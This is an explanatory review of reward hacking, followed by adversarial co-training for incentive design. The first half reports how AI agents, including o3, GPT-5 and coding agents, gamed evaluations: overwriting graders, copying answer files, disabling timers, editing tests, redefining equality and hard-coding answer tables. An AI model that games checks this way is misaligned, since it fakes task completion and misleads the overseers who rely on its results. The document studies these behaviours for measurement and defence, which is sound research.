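Greater capability helped in Riverraid, where one proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game score, which players earn partly by destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and collected points at more checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which earned them a high proxy reward without playing.

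Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. When they trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement, its true reward rose and then fell, although larger networks had not lowered the true reward with that proxy. In traffic, letting the agent control its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward. In the epidemic, giving the agent better information through more infection testing lowered the true reward slightly. The proxy reward stayed about the same in both the traffic and epidemic tests, so the agents didn't clearly gain from the harm they did.

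Nobody wants a car that never leaves the slip road, but some of the other failures depend on what one takes the true reward to be. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, as the proxy rewarded them for doing, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. By that measure, the larger networks' treatment cost more than it saved. This is a failure for a patient who mainly needs cheap treatment, but a patient who can afford the insulin might prefer it.

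A proxy can cause trouble even when it is positively correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of the cases they checked, even among the behaviours of a trained agent. Only the proxy that replaced journey time with speed had a negative correlation.

These agents were very small. One of the networks that merged properly had a single layer of four units. The results show that a better optimiser can turn a harmless reward into a harmful one, but they provide little evidence about agents that understand what the designer wants.

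### Smaller gaps among stronger coding agents

Stronger coding agents seem to come closer to doing what their designers want. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked language-model agents to write 30 programs. The reference versions range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it could run any number of times while revising its code. Each visible test covers one feature, and hidden tests check whether the features work together. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query.

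The benchmark's measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

The hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and a reference program passes both sets. An agent that fully met the specification would therefore have a gap of zero.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden results was smaller, though never zero. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which they acknowledge is a coarse measure of capability. An exam score is weak evidence of whether a model can design a large program. Weaker models also produced fewer genuine solutions in a second comparison, which divided the models by their scores on a programming benchmark.

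The gap between visible and hidden test scores can reflect incompetence as well as gaming. One database passed 100% of its visible tests but only 35% of its hidden ones because the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share information. Zhao and colleagues say this wasn't deliberate, and that deliberate exploits were rare. A weak programmer making an honest attempt could produce the same gap. A program that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests, so its gap is zero.

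The clearest exploit came from an agent asked to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The agent used an existing compiler to find the right output for every visible test program, then stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search around the agent kept whichever program scored best on the visible tests, so it replaced the real compiler with the table.

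A longer search didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it. In earlier experiments by the same team, agents spent 100 steps trying to speed up programs for graphics processors. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a gain on the visible measure was 26 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain. After 100 steps, the difference was 58 points. So although a stronger model and a longer search both make an agent more capable, they can have opposite effects on the gap.

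### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made honest success impossible in *ImpossibleBench* to separate cheating from incompetence. They took existing programming tasks and altered a test to contradict the written instructions. For instance, the instructions might require a function to return 4 for a certain input, while the altered test passes only if it returns 5. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass only by breaking the rules.

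More capable models generally cheated more. On one set of altered tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed by cheating 76% of the time. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. But newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the trend didn't hold within every model family.

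The cheating rate still mixes a model's tendency to cheat with its ability to do so, because it counts only successful attempts. Suppose a weak model tries to cheat on 80% of tasks and succeeds in a quarter of those attempts. Its measured rate is 20%. If a stronger model tries on only 30% of tasks but succeeds in 90% of those attempts, its rate is 27%. The benchmark would rank the stronger model as worse, even though it tries to cheat less often.

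Small changes to the task greatly changed how often the models cheated. On simpler problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when the prompt asked it to pass all the tests, but only 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the harder software tasks, letting GPT-5 hand the problem to a human reduced its rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 was presumably just as able to cheat under both prompts, so these differences must come mostly from how inclined it was to cheat.

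### Equal ability, unequal cheating

Models of similar ability can differ widely in how often they cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly or through shortcuts. In one task, the model must find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution takes about eight steps, but OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them in two steps.

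Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had similar success rates, 88.5% and 87.9%, but o3 took detected shortcuts in 11.8% of cases and Claude took none. Copied answers can count as successes, so o3's success rate may be somewhat inflated. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and shortcuts is only about 0.26, too weak to establish a trend with so few models.

Training seems to affect reward gaming more than general ability does. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but V3's further training relied mainly on examples of good answers, while R1-Zero's used only reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The smallest figures need some caution, because the paper lists rates as low as 0.4% for V3 but describes only ten instances per type of task, each with six steps, so a single shortcut should give a rate of 1.7%. This discrepancy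 is far too small to explain the difference between the two models.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) made the exploits easy to try to keep a model's ability from affecting how often it games the task. In one of their eight settings, the model is a sales assistant on the last day of the quarter. Its valid sales fall short of its quota, but it can reach the quota by logging a colleague's sale as its own. Even a fairly weak model can do this, so the rate of gaming mainly reflects whether the model chooses to do it.

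The study compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason at length. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier level. On average, it roughly quadrupled in the coding settings but rose by only 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training used coding problems. The comparison doesn't fully control for ability, because some of the earlier models made too little progress in the more complicated settings to reach the point where they could cheat.

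The researchers also varied how long a trained model could reason before acting. All six models they could test this way gamed the tasks more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. More reasoning can help a model find an exploit or recognize that it shouldn't use one.

### Do the models know that they are cheating?

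Misunderstanding can't explain all of this behaviour. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, which tests new AI models, describes o3 replacing a grader with code that always gave a perfect score. In another case, o3 had to write a fast program but instead found the answer the grader had already calculated and switched off the timer. When METR asked whether that plan followed the user's intentions, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, though, it reliably claimed that its exploits were what the user wanted.

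o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one of METR's collections of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. In the second, it could see the entire scoring program, but METR notes that the tasks may also have been harder and that the software around the model was different. Simply telling o3 not to cheat had little effect. According to METR's figures, as reproduced by Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, o3 planned to cheat on one task in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 70% when told "Please do not reward hack". With 20 runs per prompt, that is a difference of two runs. The prompt that worked so well on GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench also told the model what to do instead of cheating, which may be why it was more effective.

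METR also points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. It had already finished training, so its cheating is evidence of habits it learned earlier, probably on similar tasks where cheating was rewarded. The traffic agents, by contrast, were responding directly to the reward under study.

Cheating can also make it hard to say how capable a model is. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and tried to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that it completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated:

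| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the same credit for finding a flaw in the test as for doing the work. Excluding the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

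METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. But METR thinks the model's abilities aren't far beyond those of its competitors, so capability alone doesn't explain the difference. A later model that is caught cheating less often may be more honest or just better at avoiding detection.

Rogero's September 2026 overview concludes that results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. It reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that they generally do, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same general trend, but with Claude models as the exception. The overview also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a METR test, although Thaman had detected no shortcuts by its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on his standard tasks. A low rate on one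 set of tasks is evidently a poor guide to the rate on another. The newest model named in these comparisons is GPT-5.6 Sol, so they don't show whether models released since September 2026 behave differently.

### Which explanations have researchers tested?

The studies conflict less once we consider whether each agent trained on the flawed reward, whether it could have succeeded honestly, and whether the study measured its ability to game the reward or its tendency to do so.

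| Study | Trained on the flawed reward? | Honest success within reach? | What it mainly measures | Result for more capable agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, smaller agents often managed it | Ability to raise the proxy reward | Lower true reward in five of nine cases |
| Zhao and colleagues | No, but agents revised their code against the visible tests | Possible, but often too hard | Programming skill, with some cheating | Smaller gap |
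| Zhong and colleagues | No | Never | Tendency, limited by ability | Usually more cheating, but less in newer Claude models |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | No | Only in some settings | Tendency | More gaming after reinforcement learning |
| Thaman | No | Yes | Tendency | No clear link with success rate |

How often a model cheats depends a good deal on how hard its tasks are to do honestly. Suppose a model cheats on half the tasks it can't solve and never on those it can. If it can solve 60% of the tasks, it cheats on 20%. A stronger model with the same habit that can solve 90% cheats on only 5%. But if people then give the stronger model harder tasks, of which it can solve only 60%, its rate rises to 20%, the same as the weaker model's. The stronger model cheats less on the original tasks only because it can solve more of them.

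Thaman tested this idea by making the honest solution longer while leaving the available shortcuts unchanged. A successful honest run took a median of 23 steps instead of 12. All 13 models took more shortcuts, with Opus 4.5 going from none to 1.2% and o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between models, because each model is compared with itself. But the harder versions also had tighter time limits and extra decoys, so the length of the honest solution may not be the only cause.

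When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features to SpecBench, the gap on the database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9, apparently because the agents could do the work once the tests required it. But on the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. Better tests seem to help only when the agent can pass them honestly.

Researchers have also tested the effect of limiting what the agent can access. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench reduced successful cheating almost to zero, though the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. When Thaman protected the grader's files and checked each step more strictly, the average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents succeeded almost as often as before. These changes make cheating harder, but they don't show that the models have become less inclined to try.

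The evidence on reinforcement learning is less conclusive. Gaming rose in all four model pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared and in Thaman's, but training changes a model's skill as well as its habits, and the two models in a pair can differ in other parts of their training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise comes from exploits that earned reward during training and how much from the style of reasoning that such training produces. Rogero describes an experiment that bears on the first possibility, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research led o3 to believe that its users wanted one thing and its grader would reward another. As training progressed, o3 increasingly chose what the grader would reward.

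The broadest explanation is still a hypothesis. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that any reward compresses a complicated human goal into a simple score, so different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, can receive the same score. A stronger optimiser is then more likely to find the one that takes less effort. This fits the stopped car and the table of stored answers, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.5 and o3, which succeeded about equally often on the same tasks, took shortcuts at such different rates.

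None of these studies isolates the effect of capability in language models. That would require training models of several sizes on the same flawed reward, with the same data and method, and recording separately how often each one tries to cheat and how often it succeeds. Pan and colleagues came closest to the training part of this experiment, but their agents had no representation of what the designer wanted, so any exploit was simply the behaviour that scored best.

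## How is a design trained against exploiters that adapt to it?

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the reward stayed the same while the agents learned to exploit it. A designer can instead use co-training, which means training the design together with exploiters, agents that learn to profit from the design's weaknesses, so that each side adapts to the other.

The aim is to find the design whose worst result is best:

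$$\max_d \min_{a \in X(d)} W(d,a)$$

Here $W(d,a)$ is the value to the designer when agents respond to design $d$ with behaviour $a$, and $X(d)$ is the set of responses the designer wants to be safe against. An ordinary automated search tests each design against only one response, the one its search agents happened to learn.

The rule that the max-min objective picks depends on which responses $X(d)$ contains. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two rules. The first earns the designer 100 if the agent plays "left" and 50 if it plays "right". The second earns the designer 99 either way. Under both rules, left pays the agent 100 and right pays it 99. A designer who counts on the agent's best response picks the first rule, which earns 1 more than the second. But if the agent mistakenly plays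 right, it loses only 1 while the designer loses 50. If $X(d)$ includes every response within 1 of the agent's best, the max-min objective picks the second rule.

$X(d)$ can also be too large. If it contained every possible behaviour, the worst result under any income tax would be that nobody works, so good and bad taxes would score the same on the objective.

### One auction and one liar

The smallest version of co-training has a single opponent. *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game* (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020) introduced ALGnet, which trains an auctioneer network against a misreporter network. The misreporter takes the bidders' true values, outputs a false bid for each bidder, and learns to make the false bids more profitable. The auctioneer sets allocations and payments, and learns to raise revenue while making the false bids less profitable. The misreporter can reuse what it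 learned from similar values, whereas RegretNet has to search for new false bids for every set of values.

If $P$ is revenue and $R$ is the total regret from the misreporter's lies, the auctioneer minimises

$$-(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{R}) + R$$

The first part comes from a theorem about auctions with one bidder. Any such auction with revenue $P$ and regret $R$ can be converted into a truthful one with revenue $(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{R})^2$. An auction with revenue 1.00 and regret 0.01 converts to a truthful revenue of 0.81, while one with revenue 1.01 and regret 0.02 converts to only 0.75, so the first is better despite its lower initial revenue. The extra $R$ slightly favours low regret, and Rahme and colleagues found that it sped up training. Nobody knows whether the theorem extends to several bidders, so the formula is only a rule of thumb in that case.

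It does have the practical advantage of staying the same throughout training, whereas RegretNet's penalties change on a schedule that has to suit the auction. When Rahme and colleagues trained RegretNet for five bidders and ten items on the schedule meant for one bidder and two items, its revenue fell from 6.75 to 4.77.

ALGnet updates the misreporter several times for each update of the auctioneer, and stores only the current version of each. If training reached an equilibrium, the misreporter couldn't make its lies more profitable, and the auctioneer couldn't improve its score against those lies. Even then, the auction would be truthful only if the misreporter could find the best lie for every set of values. A guided search by You and colleagues found up to three times as much regret in ALGnet as ALGnet's own test had, which is a reason to doubt that such training makes the auction truthful.

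### Keeping a list of earlier opponents

An opponent that adapts can also forget. Suppose a tax office can check one part of each tax return. The table shows what a taxpayer gains, and the office loses, from each way of cheating.

| Office checks | Hide cash sales | Inflate expenses | Invent wages | Delay invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash sales | $0 | $60 | $45 | $20 |
| Expenses | $60 | $0 | $45 | $20 |
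| Wages | $60 | $60 | $0 | $20 |

If the tax office checks cash sales, taxpayers inflate their expenses, and when it switches to checking expenses, they go back to hiding cash sales. An office that responds only to the latest form of cheating can keep switching between the two checks indefinitely.

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the double-oracle method, which avoids the circle by keeping a list of strategies for each side. Each round, the method solves the small game over the listed strategies, which gives a mixture of strategies for each side. It then searches the full game for each side's best response to the other's mixture and adds any new responses to the lists. Suppose one list starts with checks on cash sales and on expenses, and the other with the two matching ways of cheating.

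- **Round 1.** Each side uses its two strategies equally often, and the office loses $30 on average. Inventing wages would gain a taxpayer $45 against these checks, so the method adds it. Checking wages would lose the office $60 against the listed cheating, so the office adds nothing.
- **Round 2.** Inventing wages gains $45 under either listed check, so taxpayers now do only that. The office's best response is to check wages, and the method adds this check.

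The office can now mix all three checks. It does best by checking cash sales 40% of the time, expenses 40% and wages 20%. Hiding cash, inflating expenses and inventing wages then each gain $36, and delaying invoices gains $20. Neither side has a better response, so the method stops without listing delayed invoices.

McMahan and colleagues prove that the method always reaches an equilibrium when there are two players, a finite number of strategies, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In this example, that means no mixture of checks can keep the office's worst average loss below $36. The best responses in each round also give a range for the final figure, which after round 1 is $30 to $45.

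The $36 depends on the office choosing its checks at random. If it announced any single check in advance, it would lose $60 per return. Audits are easy to randomise, but a designer who has to publish one fixed rule can't use a random mixture.

The method can be fast when few strategies matter. McMahan and colleagues used it to plan a robot's path across a room where an opponent had hidden a sensor. With 328 possible sensor placements, the method finished in 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, while solving the whole game at once took 104.2 seconds.

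### Training the best response

Most designs and agents have far too many strategies to search exactly. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced the exact best response with a trained one. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), stores the policies it has trained for each player and a table of how well they do against one another. Each round has three steps:

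1. A solver uses the table to choose a mixture of each player's stored policies.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy for each player against the others' mixtures.
3. Simulated games between the new policies and the stored ones fill in the missing entries of the table.

A designer could treat candidate designs as one player's policies and exploiters as the other's.

Several older methods differ only in the mixture of opponent policies they train against. Iterated best response puts all the weight on the opponent's newest policy, which makes the tax office cycle. Fictitious play weights every earlier policy equally, and the double-oracle method uses an equilibrium mixture. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents may do badly in situations those opponents never create. They give every stored policy at least a small probability to reduce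 this risk.

PSRO offers a weaker guarantee than the double-oracle method. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning may not find a good response, especially in complex tasks. If exploiter training fails, PSRO can stop improving even though a large exploit remains.

Incentive design also rarely meets the condition that one side's gain is the other's loss. When Ana shaded her bids in repeated auctions, the seller lost more than Ana gained. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that PSRO's guarantees don't hold beyond two-player games that meet this condition. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) studies a version of PSRO for more players with partly shared interests, in which a joint plan replaces each player's separate mixture of strategies. If it converges, no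 player gains by departing from the plan. But the designer may still have a better option by the max-min standard, because agents may settle on a different plan.

### A league with dedicated exploiters

In 2019, DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, using a larger population of agents with specialised roles, called the league. The league stored frozen copies of its agents as they improved. The main agents, which DeepMind wanted to play well against everyone, trained against themselves and these copies, and more often faced the opponents they tended to lose to. "Main exploiters" trained only against the current main agents. "League exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Exploiters periodically restarted from a policy learned from human games, so that they could find new weaknesses instead of getting better at exploiting old ones.

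An incentive design could take the place of a main agent, and the exploiters would then only need to profit from that one design. A league like this has no general guarantee of convergence. If its exploiters stop profiting, the designer learns only that this training procedure no longer finds a weakness.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used a smaller population to train a rule that adjusts a player's strategy between matches. In each of six rounds, they froze the rule and trained an exploiter against it. The exploiter could see the player's current strategy before choosing its own, an advantage that real opponents might lack. They then trained the rule further against a mixture of exploiters, copies of itself, simple learners and fixed strategies. In repeated matching pennies, a game where one player wins by matching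 the other's choice, the rule's exploitability fell from 0.376 to 0.144, but exploiters could still profit after six rounds. The game is also much simpler than an auction or a tax system.

### A tax that learns alongside taxpayers

The AI Economist, a tax simulation by Zheng and colleagues, trains agents on two levels. On the lower level, four workers with different abilities live on a 25-by-25 grid, where they work, trade and earn income. Each worker learns to increase its utility, which rises with the money it has after tax and falls with the work it does. On the upper level, a planner learns to set tax rates that increase the product of equality and total income. Equality is 1 if all four workers earn the same and 0 if one worker earns everything.

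The planner and the workers learn at the same time, so the workers' responses can reveal weaknesses in the planner's taxes. In the 2020 version, for example, workers shifted income between tax periods, which saves tax when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 40% of the first $50 earned in a period and 20% of anything above that. A worker who earns $50 in each of two periods pays $40 in total, while one who earns $100 in the first period and nothing in the second pays $30. If the rates were reversed, shifting income would add $10 to the worker's tax.

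A planner trained with short-sighted workers could choose falling rates without seeing this drawback. With far-sighted workers, the lost revenue shows up during training.

When the mechanism and its participants train at the same time, each also has to adapt to the other as it changes. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) instead keeps the mechanism fixed while a new set of participants learns to respond, and updates it only afterwards. The method scores the mechanism on its results over the participants' whole learning period, not just at the end.

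In one of their games, four participants each decide how much money to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the mechanism divides it among them. If it always divides the money equally, a participant who contributes $1 gets back only 40 cents of it, so contributing nothing is the most profitable choice. Participants' total welfare was higher under the learned mechanism than under four simpler rules, both with simulated learners and with human players. However, the simulated participants only tried to increase their own payoffs, and the training did not search for the responses that would be worst for the mechanism.

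### Searching for the worst equilibrium

When several agents respond to one another, a single design can have many equilibria. Workers under the same tax might trade actively or barely at all, and ordinary training may find only the outcome the designer prefers. Zhao and colleagues let $X(d)$ contain all the coarse correlated equilibria of a design $d$. These are joint plans in which no agent, deciding before it learns its own part, would gain by switching to a fixed action. The worst of these plans determines the design's score.

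Finding that plan is NP-hard in general. For some objectives, it is NP-hard even to find an equilibrium that is any worse for the designer than its best one. A test could therefore keep returning the best outcome, and the designer would have no efficient way to rule out worse ones.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem becomes manageable in "smooth" games. Let $c_i$ be agent $i$'s cost and $C$ the cost to the group. A game is smooth if there are constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ such that, for any two joint plans $x$ and $x^*$,

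$$\sum_i c_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(x^*) + \mu\, C(x)$$

The left side adds up what each agent's cost would be if it alone switched from its part of $x$ to its part of $x^*$. The inequality limits how large this total can be. It holds, for example, for drivers choosing between roads if delays grow in proportion to traffic. The theorem also requires a similar bound for a modified game in which every agent's goal is to harm the designer.

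Under these conditions, an algorithm can find in polynomial time an approximate equilibrium that does at least a fixed share of the harm done by the worst equilibrium. The share is 40% in the road example, so if the worst equilibrium would cost the designer $100, the algorithm finds one that costs at least about $40. A designer who sees a loss of $40 should therefore allow for a loss of up to $100.

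Zhao and colleagues found the provable algorithm too slow for their simulations, so they replaced its learning procedure with ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't carry the same guarantee. They train each agent on a blend of its own payoff $u_i$ and the designer's loss:

$$\frac{\lambda_i u_i - u_0}{1+\lambda_i}$$

Here $u_0$ is the designer's payoff, and $\lambda_i$ is now the weight on the agent's own payoff. Suppose one action gives both the agent and the designer 10, while another gives the agent 9 and the designer 2. With $\lambda_i = 3$, the blended scores are 5 and 6.25, so the agent takes the second action, giving up 1 of its own payoff to lower the designer's by 8. With $\lambda_i = 9$, the scores are 8 and 7.9, so the agent takes the first action. The method adjusts the weight during training to control how much of its own payoff an agent sacrifices, and the permitted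 sacrifice is called the slack, $\varepsilon$.

They tested this on a game in which two agents move around a four-by-four grid and the designer takes no actions but receives a payoff that depends on the agents' positions. Ordinary training led the agents to the game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, and the designer did well there. With more slack, the agents left this equilibrium, which lowered both the designer's payoff and their own.

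### How much slack covers which agents?

Slack turns $X(d)$ into a set of approximate equilibria, which can cover agents that differ from those in the simulation. For example, a slack of $1 includes the behaviour of an agent that optimises imperfectly and misses a gain of up to $1.

A design needs more slack when agents' goals differ from those the designer assumed. Suppose the designer thinks that two jobs are worth $10 and $12 to a worker, but each estimate is off by $1 and the worker actually values both at $11. The worker may then take the first job, which looks $2 worse to the designer, so a payoff error of $1 requires $2 of slack. Zhao and colleagues' formula allows only $1 for this case and applies the factor of 2 to imperfect optimisation instead, which looks like a slip.

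Longer horizons are much harder to cover, because an agent may accept a loss now to influence what happens later. The required slack is the agent's largest payoff in a single period divided by $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the weight it puts on the next period. If payoffs run from $0 to $10, that is $100 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $1,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. But no agent can sacrifice more than $10 in one period, so a slack of $100 already admits every possible behaviour. The bound is correct, but to cover a far-sighted agent the designer must prepare for anything, including a tax under which nobody works. A designer who chooses less slack has a more useful objective but no longer has a proof that covers far-sighted agents. Zhao and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether smaller amounts of slack still help against agents absent from training.

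### Evolved markets and tax schemes

Researchers were training rules and strategies together long before deep learning. In 2002, Steve Phelps and colleagues applied genetic programming to a simulated wholesale electricity market. Genetic programming keeps a population of small programs, discards the worst, and combines and alters the rest. Phelps and colleagues proposed evolving the auctioneer's pricing rule along with the buyers' and sellers' trading strategies, so that a market would emerge as all three adapted to one another.

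Erik Hemberg and colleagues later applied the idea to tax evasion. One population consisted of schemes, each a series of transactions intended to reduce tax, and the other of audit policies for detecting suspicious transactions. Schemes did well if they saved tax without attracting an audit, and audit policies did well if they caught the schemes. The researchers hoped to warn tax authorities which scheme might spread after a change in audit policy. The two populations oscillated, much like the tax office and taxpayers in the earlier table. The oscillation helps a forecaster anticipate what taxpayers may try next, but it makes it harder for a designer to choose one audit policy to publish, because the policy at the end of the run may be good only against the schemes that were common at that moment.

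### What goes wrong in practice

Cycling is hard to detect from training scores alone. Each new audit policy beats the current schemes, so the office seems to improve every time it switches. A designer can check for cycling by testing the latest design against exploiters saved from much earlier in training. Zhao and colleagues make the design learn more slowly than the agents, which gives the agents time to respond before the design changes again.

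Saved exploiters also help keep a design from forgetting old defences, but only if training keeps using them. Suppose a design is a single neural network, and its opponents have all switched from hiding cash to inventing wages. Further training can undo its defence against hidden cash, because that defence no longer affects its score. PSRO's table records the old exploit, while AlphaStar's league and Lee and colleagues' training mixture still include earlier opponents. ALGnet has no such record, so it depends on the misreporter finding an old lie again.

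An exploiter that learns by small improvements may keep refining the first profitable trick it finds, so even a large population of exploiters can end up using the same one. Training against ten exploiters that all hide cash sales protects the office no better than training against one. Lanctot and colleagues describe a related problem with fictitious play, which can keep producing the same best responses. Restarting exploiters gives them another chance to find a different trick. ALGnet often resets its misreporter early in training, but Rahme and colleagues did this because it sped up learning, and didn't show that it produced a wider variety of lies.

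PSRO's table grows quickly with the size of the population. With 20 stored designs and 20 exploiters, the table has 400 entries, and adding one of each requires 41 more. With five players who each have 20 policies, it has 3.2 million entries, and adding one policy per player requires about 884,000 more. Each entry may need many simulated games, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these simulations as the method's main use of computing power.

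Even searching for one bad equilibrium can take a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues used 95 processors for their method and 15 for ordinary co-training. In the tax simulation, the adversarial training sometimes failed to converge in a reasonable time, so they trained 15 candidate designs and kept nine.

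## Does training against exploiters protect against exploiters the design never met?

Training against exploiters usually helps against new exploiters that resemble the ones in training, and helps less as they differ more. The mildest test is to train another exploiter by the same method from a different random seed. A new exploiter could also use another method, be a larger model, search for longer, or have actions that the training exploiters lacked. Larger models, longer searches and new actions matter most to a designer worried about more capable agents, but most tests involve smaller changes.

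### Taxpayers with different preferences

Zhao and colleagues trained a tax planner against the worst equilibria they could find, then tested it on workers it hadn't encountered in training. Some had a different risk aversion, $\eta$. A higher $\eta$ means that extra income adds less to the utility of a worker who already has a lot. Others were trained with a reward for random behaviour, so they acted more erratically. The table shows social welfare, the product of equality and total income, under five tax policies.

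| Tax policy | Training workers ($\eta$ = 0.23) | $\eta$ = 0.11 | $\eta$ = 0.19 | $\eta$ = 0.27 | Noisy | Very noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal rates, 2018 | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez formula, from economic theory | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| Ordinary co-training | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Adversarial training | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |

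The paper reports that its method raises welfare by up to 15%, even with unseen workers. The 15% seems to come from comparing the adversarial tax (375) with no tax (326) for the workers used in training. For the other workers, the gain over no tax ranged from 1% to 23%.

Ordinary co-training is a better comparison because it isolates the effect of adversarial training. The adversarial tax scored 164 to co-training's 123 for workers with $\eta$ = 0.27, but was at most 3% better for the other unseen workers. Zhao and colleagues had also used $\eta$ = 0.27 to decide which of their adversarially trained taxes to keep and how much slack to allow. The only large advantage was therefore with workers that had influenced the choice of design, and the Saez formula did even better with them.

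None of the test workers was more capable than the training workers. The noisy ones were worse at pursuing their own interests, and the rest had slightly different goals.

The method did better in a smaller experiment, a game with random payoffs in which the designer faced three other players. Some test players were hostile and would give up part of their own payoff to reduce the designer's. Against the most hostile players, a designer trained in the ordinary way scored −232, while one trained adversarially with plenty of slack scored −53. The adversarially trained designer also did better against ordinary players, scoring 221 compared with 104. The hostile players had a new motive, but they learned by reinforcement learning like the others.

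### Six agents and one free-rider

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) compared different training exploiters on the same problem. Six agents share a resource for 100 steps. At each step one unit is available, and every agent either claims it or yields. A lone claimer gets the whole unit. If several agents claim, a fraction $c$ of the unit goes to waste and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has received least so far.

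Savcı trains the policy shared by the cooperating agents, not a payment rule. The policy still works as an incentive design for a defector, because the cooperators' responses determine what the defector can gain by claiming. Suppose $c$ = 0.3. If the others yield, a defector that claims gets the full unit. If the worst-off cooperator also claims, each of them gets 0.35. That cooperator does better by contesting than by yielding, but contesting when nobody is defecting wastes 30% of the unit, so the cooperators have to learn to recognise defectors.

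Savcı measures exploitation by dividing the defector's share of everything delivered by an equal share. A ratio of 1 is fair, and a ratio of 6 means the defector took everything. After training the cooperators, Savcı froze their policy and trained a new defector against it. If the cooperators had trained only against a defector that always claims, the new defector reached ratios of 1.90 to 2.24, depending on $c$. If they had trained against a growing league of learned defectors, it reached only 1.20 to 1.51.

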